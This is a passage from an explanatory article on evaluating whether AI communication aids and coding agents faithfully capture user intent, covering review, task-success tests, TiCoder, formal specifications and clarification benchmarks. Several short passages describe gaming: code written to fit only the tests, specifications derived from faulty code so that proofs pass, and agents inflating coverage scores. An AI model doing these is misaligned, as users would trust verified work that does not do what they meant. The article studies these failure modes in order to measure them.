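This second look can also be wrong. People forget what they meant, and may decide that a sentence was fine because the conversation went well. A user who has since changed their mind may mark a faithful message as wrong. Someone who overlooked a missing "not" the first time may overlook it again, although it should be easier to spot without a listener waiting. Showing the other person's reply might help, since a puzzling answer is often the first sign of a mistake.

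Reviewing also takes effort, and many AAC users have little to spare. Reviewing a random sample would reduce the work, but a small sample gives only a rough estimate. If a user reviews 40 messages and finds three wrong, the estimated error rate is 7.5%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 20%. Developers could also make the results look better by inviting only enthusiastic users or letting people choose which messages to review.

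Privacy limits the method further. The messages people most need to get right, such as those to a doctor or a partner, are often the ones they least want a researcher to read. Users could rate these messages on their own devices and share only the ratings.

### Whether the message gets through

Frisch and colleagues also propose judging communication by its outcome, such as whether the user managed to convey a specific idea or request an action. *Telephone Talk* measured the success of its telephone calls this way, by counting how often a business gave its opening hours.

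A stricter version would give the user a fact that neither the tool nor the listener knows. For instance, the user sees a picture of someone who wants the window shut and uses the tool to write a message about it, and the listener then tries to pick that picture from a set. The researchers know what the user meant to say without prescribing the wording, so a paraphrase counts as a success if it leads the listener to the right picture.

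The score has to allow for lucky guesses. If *s* is the share of messages that lead to the right choice and *n* is the number of pictures, then

adjusted success = (*s* − 1/*n*) / (1 − 1/*n*)

A listener who guesses among four pictures will be right 25% of the time. If 85% of the choices are right, the success rate adjusted for guessing is (0.85 − 0.25)/0.75, or 80%. Dividing the number of correct messages by the time taken gives a measure of speed that fast mistakes don't raise.

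The test catches only errors that its answer options can expose. If the pictures show a home, a school, a shop and a hospital, a listener will choose the home for both "I want to go home" and "I do not want to go home". To catch this error, at least one other option has to show the opposite meaning. Designers who want a good result could leave such options out, or choose facts that the tool's language model can easily predict.

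Listeners can also repair errors by using common sense or asking a question. This happens in real conversations too, so researchers can fairly count the message as delivered, but they should record how many questions the listener asked. The test gives little information about tone or exact wording, and people may be less careful with a fact on a card than with their own wishes.

A similar test already exists for programming. In the experiment with 243 programmers described earlier, the task description was the information the tool lacked, and hidden tests took the place of the listener.

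### Turning intent into tests

It is easier to check whether output matches what the user meant in software than in conversation, because software users can sometimes state what they want in a form that a computer can check. Lahiri calls this intent formalization. It ranges from single examples, such as the correct result for one list, to complete mathematical descriptions of what a program must do.

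TiCoder, a research system that Lahiri helped develop, uses examples. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, explain how it works:

1. The user describes a function in ordinary words.
2. A language model writes several candidate programs and several tests, each with an input and an expected result.
3. TiCoder runs every test on every candidate and picks the test that divides the candidates most evenly.
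4. The user says whether the expected result is right or wrong, or that the function isn't meant to handle that input.
5. TiCoder removes the candidates that contradict the answer, and may then ask about another test.

To choose a test, TiCoder scores how evenly it splits the candidates, dividing the number in the smaller group by the number in the larger. Suppose six of ten candidates for the duplicates request keep one copy of a repeated number and four remove every copy. A test on the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 scores 4/6, or 0.67, so the user will probably see it. If all ten keep one copy, the test scores 0, and there is no reason to show it to the user. The method therefore finds points on which the candidates differ, but it can miss a misunderstanding that they all share.

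Fakhoury and colleagues tested this with 15 programmers. Each did three tasks, one with each version of the assistant. In each task, the programmer had to identify the correct program among five candidates. A language model wrote the four faulty ones, and the correct one came from an existing benchmark.

| Version | Correct answers | Average time | Mental load out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tests | 40% | 328 seconds | 45 |
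| User judges the expected result | 84% | 284 seconds | 28 |
| User supplies the expected result | 64% | 254 seconds | 30 |

Judging two tests doubled the share of correct answers and didn't significantly change the time taken. Part of the gain arose because answering the tests correctly left only three or four programs to examine, which is also how the tool would help in practice. The improvement from 40% to 64% could be due to chance. Lahiri describes the participants as professional developers, but nine of the 15 worked in academia.

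One task was to find the smallest missing number in a list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, the answer is 0. Everyone shown 0 as the proposed result approved it, but half of those who had to supply the result wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might also have approved 3 if the tool had proposed it. A test that a user confirms can therefore contain an unnoticed error, like any other output a user accepts.

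After such an error, TiCoder removes every correct program. The researchers recommend letting users skip a test they are unsure about. Their larger evaluation leaves out these errors because the correct solution answered the questions in place of a person, acting as another perfect simulated user. In that evaluation, the share of tasks solved rose by about 46 percentage points after up to five questions.

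### When the specification is wrong

A specification is a general statement of what a program must do, and so covers more cases than a handful of examples. In one study that Lahiri cites, conditions written by language models caught one in eight real bugs in a collection of Java projects. The specification can itself be wrong, however, and Lahiri suggests checking two properties. It is sound if it accepts correct results and complete if it rejects incorrect ones. Researchers can estimate completeness by altering correct results:

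completeness = altered results that the specification rejects / altered results tried × 100%

Lahiri gives two conditions for a user who wants to remove both 2s from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. Every number in the result must appear exactly once in the original list, and every number that appears exactly once in the original list must be in the result. The correct result is 1, 3, 4. The four wrong results below are invented.

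| Wrong result | First condition alone | Both conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | rejects | rejects |
| 1, 3 | accepts | rejects |
| an empty list | accepts | rejects |
| 1, 1, 3, 4 | accepts | accepts |

The first condition has a completeness of 25%, and the two together have 75%. Lahiri offers the pair as a statement of the user's intent, but it still allows the program to repeat a number. Completeness would be 100% without the last row, which contains this mistake, so the score depends on whether someone thought to test for it.

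Verification software can prove mathematically that a program meets its specification for every possible input, but it can't check that the specification matches the user's request, because it has no access to the request. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to sort a list. If the specification requires only that the result be in increasing order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. In one part of the paper's benchmark, all 182 programs with a mismatch between request and specification still passed verification.

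The tool claimcheck translates specifications back into English. One language model describes what the specification guarantees without seeing the request, and a second compares that description with the request. Reading a request such as "sort a list" would bias the first model toward finding sorting in the specification. Letting it read the request lowered accuracy by 0.8 to 3.0 points.

Amster and colleagues tested claimcheck on 3,234 pairs in four formal languages. Their score averages the share of faithful specifications that a tool approves and the share of faulty ones that it rejects. A single model that read both sides of each pair scored 80% to 84%, or 83% to 89% when given a list of harmless rewrites and common mismatches. The score for claimcheck was 88% to 93%.

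Most of the gain came from fewer false alarms. For specifications in the language Lean, claimcheck missed nearly 12% of the faulty ones, compared with about 4% for the better-informed single model. A developer who cares mainly about unnoticed errors might prefer the single model for Lean, despite its lower average. The faults were artificial edits to textbook programs and competition problems, so they may not resemble the misunderstandings in ordinary projects.

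What the specification's writer has seen also matters. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave three language models a written requirement and a program that failed to meet it, without mentioning the failure. Only about a quarter of the specifications the models wrote for 903 such programs clearly matched the requirement. Many of the rest had invalid syntax or were too complex to classify. Current systems may do better, because the researchers had turned off the models' extended reasoning.

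The most serious failures were specifications that an incorrect program satisfied, because a developer would trust the proof. The researchers found 185 of these. In 111 (60%), the model had copied the program's mistake into the specification, and the rest were too weak to expose the mistake. An agent that writes the code before the specification can therefore misunderstand the user and still prove its code correct. Users should confirm what they want before the agent writes the code, or at least do so using a description that isn't derived from the code.

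### Asking before acting

An agent can also ask about missing details before it starts. To test this, researchers need requests with a known gap. *ClarEval* (2026) creates them by removing details, such as whether to sort in descending order, from clear programming tasks. It stores each missing detail with a keyword, so an agent that asks about the right topic can get an answer.

In *π-Bench* (2026), a simulated user has a list of hidden intents and tracks what happens to each one. The agent can satisfy an intent by inferring it from earlier sessions and files, or by asking a focused question and acting on the answer. This is fairer than counting questions alone, because an assistant that remembers the user's preferences shouldn't have to ask again.

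*FDE-Bench* (2026) uses business requests and an LLM judge. For each hidden requirement, the judge reads the agent's questions and decides what a cooperative client would reveal in reply. The client states actual values and rules when a question points to them but volunteers nothing else. The natural score is

coverage = hidden requirements that the questions uncover / all hidden requirements × 100%

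An agent can raise its coverage score by asking about everything. If a task has four hidden requirements, an agent that asks three good questions might score 75%, while one that sends a list of 40 scores 100%. Few people would answer 40 questions, least of all an AAC user who types 2 words per minute. Researchers should report the number of questions, and the effort needed to answer them, alongside coverage. A question with two on-screen options, "go home" and "not go home", can be answered with one selection.

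An agent may ask a question and then not use the answer, so a good test also has to check the finished work against each hidden requirement.

Other benchmarks measure whether agents ask for missing information at all. *AM-Bench* (2026) searches the records of agents working on incomplete tasks for explicit requests for information. In one record, the agent asks which company's transactions it should identify and where to save the result. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) sorts research agents' responses by whether the agent asks, states an assumption and proceeds, or shows no sign of noticing that information is missing. Stating an assumption can be a good compromise because the user can correct it without having to answer a question first.

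ClarEval's results depend partly on its instructions, which tell the agent to ask about ambiguous requests rather than guess. The results show whether an agent can ask useful questions when told to, but not how often it would ask in a product whose developer has trained it to proceed with the task.

The hidden requirements are also clearer than real intent, and they leave out any need that whoever wrote them didn't think of. A simulated user always knows the missing detail and gives it when asked, but a real user may not have thought about it, or may agree to whatever the agent proposes.

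### Choosing a measure

Each measure needs something different, and each has its own blind spots.

| Measure | What it needs | What it catches | What it misses | Ways to game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding score | A reference text | Output on the wrong subject | Lost negations, changed quantities | Write generic, fluent text |
| LLM judge | A reference text and human labels to check the judge | Most changes of meaning | Errors the judge overlooks | Train the system against the same judge |
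| User's later rating | A log and the user's time | Errors only the user can recognise | Errors the user forgets or misses twice | Invite only satisfied users |
| Task success | A fact the tool doesn't know, and a listener | Errors that mislead the listener | Tone, wording, errors the listener repairs | Offer easy facts or few answer options |
| User-confirmed tests | Code that runs, and examples the user can judge | Misreadings on which candidate programs differ | Misreadings that all candidates share | Propose trivial tests, or write code that fits only the tests |
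| Formal specification | A precise statement, checked against the request | Any violation of the statement | Whatever the statement leaves out | Derive the statement from the code |
| Coverage of clarifying questions | A list of hidden requirements | Gaps the agent fails to ask about | Unlisted needs, answers the agent ignores | Ask about everything |

For a tool that people already use, the user's later rating is probably the best measure to start with, because it is the only one of these measures that covers messages people chose to send and doesn't need a reference text. Task success suits laboratory comparisons. Similarity scores are most useful for screening models before anyone tries them, if the test sentences include reversals.

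### A small set of figures to report

A developer who publishes a figure for speed could publish three others with it:

- the share of accepted output that users later identify as an unnoticed error
- how serious those errors were
- how many messages or tasks users abandoned

Speed should include the time spent reading suggestions and making corrections. Counting abandoned messages matters because a tool that makes people give up on difficult messages could otherwise have a lower error rate.

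Clinicians can grade errors in medical transcription by their clinical impact. In *WER is Unaware*, Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues (2025) asked two clinicians to read 298 transcribed patient remarks that contained errors and rate whether each error would have changed their understanding of the patient's condition, and if so, whether the clinical impact was minimal or significant. The clinicians agreed on 79% of the remarks, and most disagreements were between no change and minimal impact.

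Ellis and colleagues then adjusted an LLM judge to match the clinicians, with the heaviest penalty for dismissing a significant error as harmless. The judge agreed with the clinicians on 90% of 50 test remarks, but with such a small sample, its true accuracy could be from about 79% to 96%. Several of the researchers work for a company that sells automated calls to patients, so an independent test would be useful.

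With a similar scale, a developer could combine minor and serious errors into one figure:

weighted harm = minor errors + *w* × serious errors

The weight *w* says how many minor errors are as bad as one serious error. The figures below are invented.

| Per 100 messages | Slower tool | Faster tool |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per message | 60 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Minor unnoticed errors | 2 | 4 |
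| Serious unnoticed errors | 0 | 1 |
| Weighted harm if *w* = 5 | 2 | 9 |
| Weighted harm if *w* = 50 | 2 | 54 |

A user might accept the faster tool's extra errors when chatting with friends, but probably not when discussing medication. The developer should therefore publish the separate counts so that users can decide how much weight to give errors, which they can't do with a throughput figure alone.

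For coding agents, the person who requested a change could check whether a random sample of merged work does what they meant. A maintainer's review would also judge quality, but neither that review nor whether the code is kept can replace the requester's check. Planting errors in the sample could show how many mistakes the checkers miss.

Serious errors are rare, so a small sample can miss them. If users review 100 messages and find no serious errors, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. At that rate, someone who sends 50 messages a day would average more than one serious error a day.
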